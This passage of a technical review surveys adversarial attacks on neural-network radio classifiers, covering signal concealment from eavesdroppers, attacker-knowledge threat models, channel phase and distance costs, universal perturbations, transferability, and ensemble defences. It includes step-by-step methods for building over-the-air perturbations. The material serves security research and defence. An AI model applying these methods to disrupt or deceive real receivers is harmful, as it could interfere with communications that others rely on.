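| BPSK | −4 dB | accuracy close to 0% | about 4 dB more transmit power for the same BER |
| 16QAM | −4 dB | more accurate than without the attack at the same BER | BER of about 16%, even without noise |
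| 16QAM | 0 dB | more accurate than without the attack at the same BER | BER of about 25%, even without noise |

For QPSK, the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power, or 2.5 times as much, to keep the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% while maintaining the same BER. With 8PSK, which uses eight phases, bit errors appeared even without noise when the PSR was −8 dB or higher. Flowers and colleagues concluded that hiding an 8PSK signal equally well would generally require error correction.

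The spacing of the symbols explains most of the difference. If the average power is 1, half the distance between neighbouring symbols is 1 for BPSK, 0.71 for QPSK and 0.32 for 16QAM. A perturbation at a PSR of −4 dB has a typical amplitude of 0.63, which is too small to turn one BPSK symbol into the other but large enough to turn a 16QAM symbol into its neighbour.

The 16QAM example also shows why "any error" can be too weak a goal for concealment. The easiest error to cause may be to make the classifier mislabel the signal as 64QAM, and an eavesdropper who knows that classifiers confuse the two could try decoding it both ways.

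### Adding the bit error rate to the calculation

In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) gave the partner an error-correcting code in which two thirds of the transmitted bits carry data. Their transmitter used PGD with an L2 limit of 3 on blocks of 128 symbols. Each block had an energy of 128, so the perturbation's energy was up to 9/128 (7%) of the block's, a PSR of −11.5 dB.

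The table gives the eavesdropper's accuracy at an SNR of 20 dB and the effect on the partner. GFSK and CPFSK encode data in the wave's frequency, and 4PAM uses four amplitudes.

| Scheme | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with perturbation | Partner's bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2.0% | none |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% | none |
| BPSK | 100% | 76.0% | none |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7.0% | none |
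| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% | very few at high SNR |
| 4PAM | 100% | 9.6% | very few at high SNR |
| 16QAM | 48.0% | 37.6% | many |
| 64QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% | the most |

The eavesdropper's average accuracy fell from 87% to 33%, but the effect varied widely between modulation schemes. The method worked very well for QPSK and hardly at all for CPFSK. The two QAM schemes suffered the most bit errors, yet the eavesdropper's accuracy on them, already close to 50%, fell by only 10 to 15 percentage points.

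Hameed and colleagues then included the BER in the optimisation in two ways. The first maximises

L − λe

where L is the eavesdropper's loss, e is the partner's BER and λ sets how much the BER counts. The second calculates the direction in which the BER changes fastest and removes that component from every step, so that the perturbation moves only in directions that should leave the BER unchanged. The BER comes from counting errors, so it has no usable gradient for a single signal. Hameed and colleagues estimated one by adding small random changes and counting the errors again.

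At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both versions fooled the eavesdropper about as well as plain PGD and caused fewer bit errors, provided λ was large in the first version. For 64QAM, the BER was still much higher than without a perturbation. A stronger code, in which only half of the transmitted bits carried data, lowered the data rate by a quarter but eliminated the first version's bit errors for 64QAM at SNRs of 16 dB and above.

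The eavesdropper can also respond by changing how it trains its network. Hameed and colleagues trained the network on signals from 21 SNR levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. It then recognised over 60% of signals even when the researchers added the perturbation directly to what the eavesdropper received, which is an ideal case for the transmitter. Some of the improvement probably came from having about 20 times as much training data.

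The transmitter must also know, or guess, which network the eavesdropper uses. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) criticises an earlier concealment method for assuming perfect knowledge of that network, and predicts that the method would fail against several eavesdroppers with different models. DelVecchio's 2020 results are more favourable to the transmitter. He designed perturbations on one network and tested them on others, including one with a different architecture and different training data. In one setting, the eavesdroppers' accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original result.

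### Perturbations that survive a filter

An eavesdropper normally filters a signal before classifying it, to remove noise outside the signal's frequency band. The filter also removes any part of the perturbation outside the band. DelVecchio identified this weakness in an earlier method, in which a second neural network generates the perturbation. That network's training balances three losses, which measure the eavesdropper's accuracy, the partner's bit errors and the perturbation's power. DelVecchio kept most of the perturbation within the band by changing the symbols before the transmitter shapes them into a waveform. For QPSK, this made the bit error rate and the concealment only slightly worse.

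Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, build the filter into PGD. At each step, they pass the gradient through the filter they expect the eavesdropper to use, so the perturbation stays within the band. They then keep the perturbation only at the points in time that most influence the classifier. They test the method on simulated signals with 26 modulation schemes, at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified signals whose label changes.

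| Method | Fooling rate without a filter | Fooling rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.88% | 41.08% |
| PGD | 97.65% | 44.62% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.01% | 45.26% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.55% | 44.07% |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 92.84% | 90.17% |

The filter lowered the PSR of the FGSM perturbation by only 1.59 dB, or about 31% of its power, yet the fooling rate fell by more than half. The lost power probably explains only part of this drop, because the filter also changes the shape of the perturbation. The new method's fooling rate was never below 87.9% with three other types of filter and with wider bandwidths.

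Wen and colleagues say that perturbations must stay small to protect the partner's reception, but they report no bit error rates. This omission matters because the partner also has a filter, which would remove the out-of-band part of an ordinary perturbation but would probably let through one designed to pass the eavesdropper's filter. After filtering, the new method's perturbation is about 1.3 dB stronger relative to the signal than FGSM's.

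Dense modulation schemes are the most likely to be affected. At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation's typical amplitude is 0.1 for a signal with an average power of 1, while half the distance between neighbouring 64QAM symbols is 0.15. The perturbation would use up much of that margin even without noise.

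## State what the attacker knows: the model, the signal and the channel

Most of the power figures for targeted and non-targeted attacks come from experiments in which the attacker knows the network completely and changes its input directly. An attacker who transmits the perturbation needs to know more, because it has to reach the receiver with the right timing, strength and phase. Readers can't tell from the label "white-box" whether the attacker knows any of these.

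Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that box labels are unreliable even for systems without a radio channel. One paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows nearly everything about the model except its training data, while another calls the same attacker "white-box". They recommend dropping the box terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each system component is perfect, limited or zero.

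### Six things an attacker may know

Huang and colleagues (2011) consider what an attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features, the training data and the input data. In wireless systems, what the attacker knows about the channel and the timing also matters.

| Knowledge | Why it matters | How an outsider might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | they determine the gradient | buy the same product or find a published model |
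| Training data | it allows a close imitation of the network | use a public dataset or record signals |
| Input features | the perturbation must survive filtering, scaling and other processing | study an identical receiver |
| Signal being sent | the gradient depends on the current input | predict the fixed parts, such as a preamble |
| Channel gain to the receiver | it changes the perturbation's strength and phase | measure it when the receiver transmits |
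| Timing | each sample of the perturbation must meet the right sample of the signal | detect the start of a packet |

An attacker's knowledge of the input features is easy to overlook. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a model perfectly but nothing about its preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system. Adesina and colleagues report that perturbations designed for models that use signals over time don't necessarily fool models that use frequencies.

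The attacker has difficulty knowing the signal because it has to transmit at the same time as the legitimate transmitter. By the time it has overheard a sample, it is too late to perturb that sample. The attacker can predict the preamble, which is the same in every packet, but not the data that follow.

An attacker can measure its channel to the receiver more easily if the receiver also transmits on the same frequency, because a radio path has nearly the same gain in both directions. This method doesn't work against a spectrum monitor that never transmits.

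An over-the-air attack is white-box only if the attacker knows exactly each item on the list that affects the perturbation. If the attacker lacks exact knowledge of even one, such as the channel, the attack is gray-box.

A threat model needs separate entries for knowledge of the receiver's input and knowledge of the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Kim and colleagues, whose channel-aware attacks start from the white-box case, write that an attacker who knows the input "consequently" knows this channel. But before the attack, the input contains only noise and the legitimate signal as changed by its own channel, so it reveals nothing about the attacker's channel.

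### The cost of an unknown phase

Like the class scores, the loss changes almost linearly for a small perturbation:

L(r + h_a d) ≈ L(r) + ∇L · (h_a d)

Here r is the received signal without the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the perturbation to arrive as ε∇L / ‖∇L‖₂, the perturbation given by the fast gradient method. If it does, the loss rises by ε‖∇L‖₂.

Now suppose the channel rotates the perturbation by an angle θ that the attacker didn't expect. If the gradient for one sample is (g_I, g_Q), the rotated version is

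(g_I cos θ − g_Q sin θ, g_I sin θ + g_Q cos θ)

Its dot product with the original gradient is (g_I² + g_Q²) cos θ, because the two terms with sin θ cancel. Adding up all the samples gives

change in loss ≈ ε‖∇L‖₂ cos θ

For example, rotating the gradient (3, 4) by 60 degrees gives about (−1.96, 4.60). Its dot product with (3, 4) is about 12.5, half of the 25 it would be without the rotation.

The effect grows with the perturbation's amplitude, so restoring it fully takes 1/cos² θ times the power.

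| Phase error | Effect that remains | Extra power to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | none |
| 30° | 87% | 1.2 dB |
| 45° | 71% | 3 dB |
| 60° | 50% | 6 dB |
| 80° | 17% | 15 dB |
| 90° | 0% | no amount is enough |
| 120° | −50% | extra power helps the classifier |

Beyond 90 degrees, the perturbation lowers the loss and makes the correct label more likely.

Small movements cause large phase errors. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so a path 2.1 cm longer than the attacker thinks rotates the perturbation by 60 degrees, and one 3.1 cm longer rotates it by 90 degrees.

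If the attacker does not know the phase, every angle is equally likely and the average effect is zero. The perturbation keeps at least half its maximum effect in a third of cases and helps the classifier in half. An attacker with four times the power needed at the right phase would therefore succeed a third of the time. In this linear model, no amount of power raises the success rate above one half. A real network stops behaving linearly when the perturbation is strong, and can then make errors at any phase.

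The phase can also drift within a window if the attacker's oscillator doesn't match the transmitter's. A mismatch of 7.8 kHz, about 3 parts per million at 2.4 GHz, rotates the perturbation's phase by a full cycle in 128 microseconds. If the gradient is spread evenly over the window, the parts of the perturbation that help the attack cancel the parts that hurt it.

An attacker can instead design a perturbation for all phases at once. *SATversary* (2025) studies jamming against a system that identifies satellite transmitters by their radio fingerprints. Jamming signals designed with phase synchronisation did no better than those designed with random phase shifts, and often did worse, especially at high power. *SATversary* gives overfitting as the likely explanation, because random shifts force the signal to work more generally. With a signal designed this way, the attacker only has to align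 it with the symbols.

The linear formula can't explain this success, because any perturbation's effects at θ and θ + 180 degrees cancel, making the average over all phases zero. A perturbation that works at every phase must rely on nonlinear behaviour that the formula leaves out, which probably takes more power.

### The cost of distance

Received power falls roughly as 1/D^γ, where D is the distance and γ is the path loss exponent. In free space γ is 2, so doubling the distance reduces received power by 6 dB. Kim and colleagues use 2.7 to represent an urban cellular network, which increases that loss to 8.1 dB.

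Suppose an attacker needs a PSR of −10 dB at the right phase:

- At the same distance from the receiver as the legitimate transmitter, the attacker needs a tenth of the transmitter's power.
- At twice the distance, it needs 65% of the transmitter's power.
- At twice the distance and with a phase error of 60 degrees, it needs 2.6 times the transmitter's power.

In the last case the perturbation reaches the receiver at a PSR of −4 dB, so it is also much easier to notice.

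### Attacks that correct for the channel

In 2020, Kim and colleagues simulated how much an attacker gains by taking the channel into account. The simulated attack targeted a modulation classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained the classifier on half of the RML2016.10a dataset, tested it on the other half and set the SNR to 10 dB in the main comparisons. The attacker knew the network, the input and the channel, and its perturbation arrived in sync with the signal.

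The attacker's channel combined path loss over 10 units of distance, random shadowing by obstacles, and Rayleigh fading, which models many reflected copies of a signal adding up at random. The path loss may be larger than intended, because the paper's formula applies the exponent of 2.7 to the channel gain, which multiplies amplitude. Taken literally, the formula gives a loss of 54 dB. An exponent of 2.7 normally describes power, which would give a loss of 27 dB.

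Kim and colleagues compared a perturbation that ignored the channel with three that corrected for it. Write d_j for sample j of the perturbation that should arrive, h_j for the channel gain at that sample and h_j* for its complex conjugate, which has the same magnitude and the opposite angle. Up to a common factor that keeps the transmitted power within the limit, the attacker sends:

- d_j / h_j in the channel inversion attack, so the perturbation arrives with exactly the intended shape
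- h_j* d_j / (|h_j|² + λ) in the minimum mean squared error attack, which balances shape against power through λ
- h_j* d_j in the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack, which corrects the phase and puts more power where the channel is strong

For example, suppose the intended perturbation has two samples, both equal to 1, the channel gains are 1 and 0.1, and the transmitted energy is limited to 1. Channel inversion puts nearly all the energy into the sample with the weaker channel gain, and both samples arrive with an amplitude of about 0.1. MRPP sends 0.995 and 0.0995, which arrive as 0.995 and 0.00995. The sum of the arriving amplitudes, which determines the first-order effect here, is 0.2 for inversion and 1.0 for MRPP. Inversion would need about 14 dB more power to match MRPP.

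MRPP amounts to taking the gradient with respect to the signal the attacker sends rather than the signal the receiver gets. In the linear model, no other perturbation of the same transmitted power raises the loss more.

The simulation results were consistent with this reasoning. At low PNR, the attack that ignored the channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Channel inversion was less effective than MRPP. A non-targeted MRPP attack that recalculated the gradient in several steps was the most effective at most PNR levels. At a given PNR, the MRPP attack also left the classifier less accurate when the SNR was lower.

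The PNR in these comparisons seems to measure the attacker's transmit power limit rather than the received power. At equal received power, channel inversion would deliver the ideal perturbation shape and should do at least as well as MRPP. The results therefore show how much an attacker with a given transmitter gains from knowing the channel, but they aren't comparable with results at the same PNR measured at the receiver.

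Some of the attacks use a targeted method for an untargeted goal. The attacker tries all ten wrong labels and keeps the one that needs the least power, so its goal is to cause any error.

### Knowing only the channel's statistics

Kim and colleagues next gave the attacker only the probability distribution of the channel. The attacker proceeds in four steps:

1. It draws many random channels from the distribution.
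2. It designs a perturbation for each, using the known network and input.
3. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for most of the variation among these perturbations.
4. It transmits a signal in that direction at full power.

Kim and colleagues call this a white-box attack with limited channel information. It is a gray-box attack, because the attacker knows the network, input and timing exactly but knows only the channel's statistics.

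They also tested the opposite case, an attacker who knew the exact channel but not the current input. This attacker used 40 inputs collected earlier to build a universal perturbation, meant to work on many inputs. It did better than the attacks that used only the channel's distribution. At high PNR it also beat the channel inversion attack, which used both the exact channel and the exact input. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, a shorter version of the work, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) had already concluded that knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the exact input.

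The phase calculation suggests why. The attacker can learn from the distribution how strong the channel usually is, but not which phase to choose, because every phase is equally likely in the usual model of Rayleigh fading. Both attackers are classed as gray-box even though one is clearly more dangerous than the other.

### Attacking several receivers at once

A perturbation corrected for one channel arrives at another receiver with the wrong phases. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers whose networks had the same architecture but different training data. A perturbation designed for the first receiver had no effect on the second.

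To fool both receivers, the attacker can design a perturbation for each one and add the two, or calculate a single perturbation direction from both channels and both networks. The joint calculation worked better at every perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). Weighting the receivers equally worked best when their channels had the same distribution. When the second channel's fading had twice the variance, the best weights tested were two thirds for the first receiver and one third for the second.

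Fooling several receivers also takes more power. If the ideal perturbations for two receivers are unrelated and equally strong, splitting the power between them leaves each with 71% of the effect, so the attacker needs 3 dB more power to restore it, or 10 dB more for ten receivers. To exploit the gradient of each receiver's network, the attacker also has to know each receiver's channel.

Kim's dissertation, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2022), reports that attack success rises with the number of antennas, which give the attacker more channels to choose from.

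### Over-the-air experiments since 2025

Newer work tests what happens when an attacker has to measure the channel or the timing instead of being given it.

A real attacker has to detect a packet before transmitting, so the start of the packet arrives clean. To study the effect of this timing on device fingerprinting, Ma and colleagues added a universal perturbation only after detection and a further delay of up to 1 millisecond. The attack was weaker than one that covered the whole packet, but a higher PSR could nearly make up the difference. The linear model predicts a similar trade-off. If the perturbation covers only half of an evenly sensitive input, it has half the effect, and the attacker needs 6 dB more power to compensate.

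*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack* (2026) describes a real-time test, using software radios, of an attack meant to stop Wi-Fi systems from recognising what people are doing. The attacking radio estimates the channel from the training sequence in received Wi-Fi packets, calculates a perturbation with a neural network and transmits an altered training sequence, 50 times a second. Each perturbation takes about 220,000 arithmetic operations. At low PSR, the live attack succeeded more often than the same attack processed offline.

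Despite "zero-knowledge" in the paper's title, this attack depends on a measured channel. Some tests also used high power, with PSRs of −4 and −3 dB, yet 99.7% and 96.3% of packets still got through. Nearly all the bit errors fell in a few packets, where the perturbation ruined the receiver's channel estimate. If the errors had been spread evenly, the bit error rates of 0.03% and 0.06% would have spoiled most 8,000-bit packets.

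*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) covers more kinds of imperfect knowledge, but only in simulation. The attack targets communication systems that use neural networks as both transmitter and receiver. The experiments separate errors caused by the perturbation from those the channel would have caused anyway. The perturbation caused additional errors under Rayleigh fading, channel-estimation errors, timing and frequency offsets, and extra path loss, although these conditions could weaken it.

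These results show that an attacker without exact channel knowledge may still be harmful, but usually has to make up for the missing knowledge with more power or more measurement.

### The dispute over white-box tests

Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that security shouldn't rest on secrecy, to justify assuming that the attacker knows a lot. If a classifier is safe only while its weights are secret, one leak makes every receiver that uses it vulnerable. An attacker who can buy the same receiver may not need a leak. Huang and colleagues still compared several levels of knowledge in some of their experiments. When they poisoned a detector of unusual network traffic, for example, they tested uninformed, locally informed and globally informed attackers.

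Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers with full knowledge are rare and that real attackers use methods that take less effort. They searched a database of over 1,600 reported AI failures and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also examined a commercial phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20).

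This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample could have missed gradient-based attacks. A perturbation that fooled the detector completely would have produced a confident wrong answer, so the page would not have been among the uncertain ones. The researchers also selected pages by eye, and a gradient-based perturbation can be too small to see. They acknowledge that they can't be certain how the pages were made. When Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) presented the paper, they addressed whether real attackers compute gradients by saying "We cannot prove it (yet)."

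Later work repeats the argument without adding much evidence about real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can neither see the gradients nor query the system. It relies on work by Apruzzese for its claim that real cases are absent. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that researchers often give the attacker more access than real systems allow, but that every threat model examined applied to some system in practice.

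The two sides disagree less than you would think from their slogans. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test attackers with perfect knowledge. They object to companies spending money to defend against unlikely attacks while cheaper ones still work. How likely an attack is depends on who would want to carry it out, so evidence from phishing is little help in judging how likely a military opponent is to try to mislead a spectrum monitor.

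For radio, Kerckhoffs' principle also covers only part of the list. It is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training data and preprocessing, since these are design secrets that can leak and then stay known. The channel, however, depends on the attacker's position and changes when anything moves, so the attacker has to measure it again each time. A defender can reasonably count on the attacker having some uncertainty about the channel, but shouldn't treat it as a secret, because an attacker with a clear line of sight to a receiver that often transmits may measure it well.

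### What a white-box result establishes

A successful white-box attack proves that a perturbation within the stated limit can make the model fail, but it doesn't show whether anyone could deliver it over the air or how often an attacker would try.

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) attack 5G receivers in which a neural network estimates each bit and an error-correcting decoder refines the estimates in ten rounds. Their white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the current channel from the legitimate transmitter. The perturbation, 3,584 complex numbers, reaches the receiver's antennas in perfect sync, without passing through a channel of its own. Saini and colleagues conclude that they have found a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that would work over the air.

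A failed white-box attack is harder to interpret. It rules out success by an attacker who knows less only if the attack makes good use of full knowledge. When Saini and colleagues applied standard gradient methods to the whole receiver, the perturbations did hardly more damage than random noise of the same power, except at high PSR. On its own, this result might have suggested that the receiver was robust.

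The decoder had hidden the gradient by shrinking it. It combines its confidence in different bits with a function that is almost flat when confidence is high, so each decoding round makes the gradient roughly 10 to 100 times smaller. For one receiver, the gradient's length was about 10⁻⁷ measured through the decoder and 10⁻³ measured just before it. Saini and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. One uses the errors after every round, so the early rounds still provide a gradient, and the other attacks the bit estimates before they enter the decoder. At the same power, both raised the share of blocks received with errors by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

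The two methods differed much more when the attacker had to design the perturbation on some channels and use it on others. At low PSR, attacking the estimates before the decoder caused up to 1,000 times as many block errors on unseen channels as the other method.

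## Attacks without access to the model

An attacker needs a model to calculate a gradient. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model can estimate the gradient from its outputs over many queries, or design the perturbation on a surrogate and rely on its transferability to the victim's model. A universal perturbation lets the attacker transmit without knowing the current signal, but the attacker still has to design it on some model. Using one therefore doesn't by itself make an attack black-box.

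| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | control of the input and sight of the output, many times over | weights, architecture and training data |
| Transfer of a perturbation made for one signal | a surrogate and the current signal | any access to the victim's model |
| Universal perturbation made on the victim's model | the model and a sample of typical signals | the current signal |
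| Universal perturbation made on a surrogate | a surrogate and a sample of typical signals | the current signal and the victim's model |

An outsider with a transmitter is usually limited to the last of these.

### Why queries rarely work against a receiver

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes distinguish score-based from decision-based query attacks. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's scores and uses them to estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one input value at a time:

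∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h e_i, y) − L(x, y)) / h

Here h is a small number and e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A window of 128 samples has 256 values, so estimating one gradient takes 257 queries and a ten-step attack takes 2,570.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label the model assigns to each input. The attacker can start with one correctly labelled input and one mislabelled input, test the point halfway between them, and keep halving the interval in which the label changes. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance.

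Online image classifiers allow both methods, because anyone can submit the same picture thousands of times with small changes and see each result. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that a receiver does not return its outputs to an outsider, and Owfi and colleagues consider access to a modulation classifier's outputs rarely feasible.

Even if the attacker can see the scores, they might not be enough. The formula compares two inputs that differ in a single value, but the data, noise and channel all change from one window to the next. Together, these changes would usually hide the effect of altering that one value.

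The lack of feedback also rules out some ways of training an attack. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack*, the work on Wi-Fi activity recognition, explains that reinforcement learning would require feedback on how much each perturbation reduced the target's accuracy. The attack instead uses imitation learning, training a network to copy perturbations calculated beforehand on a surrogate model.

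Queries are more plausible for an attacker inside the network, such as a malicious Open RAN application.

### How to build a universal perturbation

Sadeghi and Larsson build a universal perturbation from the gradients of many signals:

1. Collect N typical signals with their correct labels.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each signal and scale it to length 1. Call the result n_i.
3. Stack these gradients into a matrix with N rows and 256 columns.
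4. Find the first principal direction of the matrix, the unit vector v for which Σ (n_i · v)² is largest.
5. Scale v to the allowed length, which gives d = εv.

In the linear model, n_i · v is the perturbation's effect on signal i as a share of the largest possible effect. Suppose each input had only two values and the three gradients were (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The common direction is (1, 0), and the perturbation has 100%, 80% and 80% of the largest possible effect on the three signals.

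The sum of squares is the same for v and −v, but here −v would lower the loss on all three signals. The published algorithm doesn't specify which sign to use, so an attacker should try both on the sample signals.

The method depends on the gradients of different signals pointing in similar directions. If they were unrelated, a fixed direction in 256 dimensions would typically have an overlap of only 1/16 with the gradient of a new signal, and the attacker would need 24 dB more power. Random noise has the same small overlap, and half the time it shifts the signal in the direction that helps the classifier.

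Exact timing may not matter either. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted the perturbation within the window, moving the samples that fell off the end back to the start. The shifted versions did nearly as much damage as the original, possibly because convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position in the window. An attacker could therefore repeat the 128-sample pattern without a break, and every window would contain a shifted copy. However, the test didn't cover the phase rotation that the channel causes, which is different from a shift in time.

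### The 2018 attack on a modulation classifier

Sadeghi and Larsson tested these ideas on VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional layers that others had designed for the RML2016.10a dataset. They used half of the dataset for training and half for testing.

Their white-box attack used knowledge of the network and each signal. It tried every wrong label and used the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's decision. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB), the attack could make the network misclassify every signal at all three SNRs tested.

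The universal perturbation designed on the same network halved its accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. If the SNR was 10 dB, as in the paper's timing tests, the PNR was again 0 dB, so the universal perturbation was about half as effective as one tailored to each signal. It took 0.3 seconds to calculate from 50 signals, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an older, less effective method. Gaussian noise of equal power reduced accuracy much less.

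For the black-box attack, Sadeghi and Larsson designed a universal perturbation on a fully connected network and shifted it at random. It was about as effective against VT-CNN2 as the white-box universal perturbation. Using a substitute model therefore made little difference when the attacker already didn't know the signal. This comparison doesn't show that the black-box attack matched an attack tailored to the signal.

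The experiment also favored the attacker. The surrogate and the classifier were probably trained on the same dataset, since the paper mentions no separate data for the surrogate, and the perturbation reached the classifier without passing through a channel.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) extended the black-box attack to systems that use neural networks as both transmitter and receiver. A well-designed perturbation raised the share of blocks received with errors by orders of magnitude and did more damage than jamming. Conventional error-correcting codes withstood both the perturbation and jamming better than the neural networks did.

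### What a surrogate must share with the victim

In the linear model, a perturbation designed on a surrogate raises the victim's loss by

ε‖∇L_v‖₂ cos φ

where ∇L_v is the gradient of the victim's network and φ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. The formula has the same form as the one for an unknown channel phase, so an angle of 60 degrees again costs half the effect. The two losses roughly multiply. An attacker who loses half the effect to the surrogate and half to the channel keeps a quarter, and needs 12 dB more power.

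*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) compared how perturbations designed for one network architecture affect others, using fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and convolutional-recurrent networks. A perturbation always did less damage to the other architectures than to the one it was designed for. With iterative attacks on RML2016.10a, weak perturbations designed for the other three networks had almost no effect on the convolutional-recurrent network.

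A network is easier to attack through a surrogate that resembles it. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports that attacks transferred well between transformers that differed in size and number of layers but had the same basic design.

These results seem to conflict with those of the 2018 attack, which transferred well from a fully connected network to a convolutional one. One possible reason is that a universal perturbation exploits features that many signals share, and different networks may respond more similarly to those features than to a single signal. The tasks also differed. Sahay and colleagues used only four modulation schemes from each dataset, and none of their sets included both 16QAM and 64QAM, which classifiers easily confuse.

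The clearest evidence that training data affects whether attacks transfer between models comes from outside wireless. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares 60 detectors of manipulated media in 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs. Transfer depended on the architecture, the pretraining and how well the training data matched. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests four cases, in which the attacker shares the defender's data and architecture, only the data, only the architecture, or neither. Radio experiments often let the attacker use the defender's data, which a real attacker who records signals through a different channel can't fully match.

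**Features.** Some classifiers use the signal's frequency components, which the receiver calculates from the I/Q samples with a Fourier transform. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) designed one-step perturbations on a convolutional network that used I/Q samples. They limited the perturbation to what they describe as 2% of the signal's power, a PSR of −17 dB. Accuracy fell from 98.92% to 23.58% on that network, but only from 99.19% to 76.81% on a network with the same architecture that used frequency components.

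The table adds examples from the 2021 study. The last column shows the accuracy loss of the network using the other features, divided by that of the attacked network.

| Network and dataset | Attack designed on | Accuracy of attacked network | Accuracy with the other features | Share of loss that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, RML2016.10b | I/Q samples, one step | 23.58% | 76.81% | 30% |
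| Convolutional, RML2016.10a, PNR 5 dB | I/Q samples, one step | 39.14% | 89.50% | 16% |
| Convolutional-recurrent, RML2016.10a, PNR 5 dB | frequencies, one step | 31.03% | 94.25% | 8% |
| Convolutional-recurrent, RML2018.01a, PNR 10 dB | I/Q samples, one step | 25.87% | 40.36% | 80% |
| Convolutional, RML2018.01a, PNR 5 dB | frequencies, several steps | 59.89% | 64.04% | 89% |

Perturbations designed for one type of feature may therefore fail to fool a network that uses the other, though they sometimes succeed. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that the protection may depend on the dataset.

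The Fourier transform only converts the signal into frequency components, so the PSR stays the same and the second network still receives the whole perturbation. The attack fails when that network is insensitive to this particular pattern. An attacker who knows that the receiver uses frequency components can design the perturbation on them and convert it back into a signal to transmit. The choice of features therefore protects a receiver mainly when the attacker is wrong about which features it uses.

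An attacker without access to the model may still need to know how the victim divides a signal into inputs. According to *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack*, six earlier attacks on activity recognition, including one that used a surrogate in place of the victim's model, all required the victim's sampling rate, window and duration. The paper's own attack needs none of these. On data from five environments, it reduced seven types of model to the level of random choice. In live tests, it succeeded more than half the time at a PSR of −4 dB. But the attacker is the Wi-Fi router that sends the signal, so the attack doesn't have to align a perturbation with someone else's transmission. The attacker also needs labelled recordings of the activities to train the surrogate.

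### Improving transfer and resisting it

The smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate may transfer poorly, because it barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary and may not cross the victim's. The Carlini–Wagner method has a setting, κ, that requires the wrong label to win by a margin. Sahay and colleagues tested it on an ensemble of networks with the same architecture, using frequency components. The ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 36.92% with no margin to 16.78% with κ = 20, close to the surrogate's 15.67%.

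*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* describes another approach, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for perturbations effective against several surrogate systems at once, without querying the real one. A perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

Sahay and colleagues built a defence on the same reasoning. Their receiver averages the outputs of convolutional and convolutional-recurrent networks, some using I/Q samples and others frequencies. They attacked it with perturbations designed on VT-CNN2 at a PNR of 8 dB:

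| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 22.23% |
| Ensemble with one architecture and one type of feature | 25.94% |
| Noise added to the training data | 47.86% |
| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.33% |
| Mixed ensemble, also trained with noise | 90.53% |

Simply adding more networks hardly helped, which fits the evidence that perturbations transfer well between similar networks. The mixed ensemble did much better, but the attacker designed the perturbation on a single network using one type of feature. An attacker who expected the ensemble could use surrogates that cover both architectures and both types of feature.

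### Many universal perturbations instead of one

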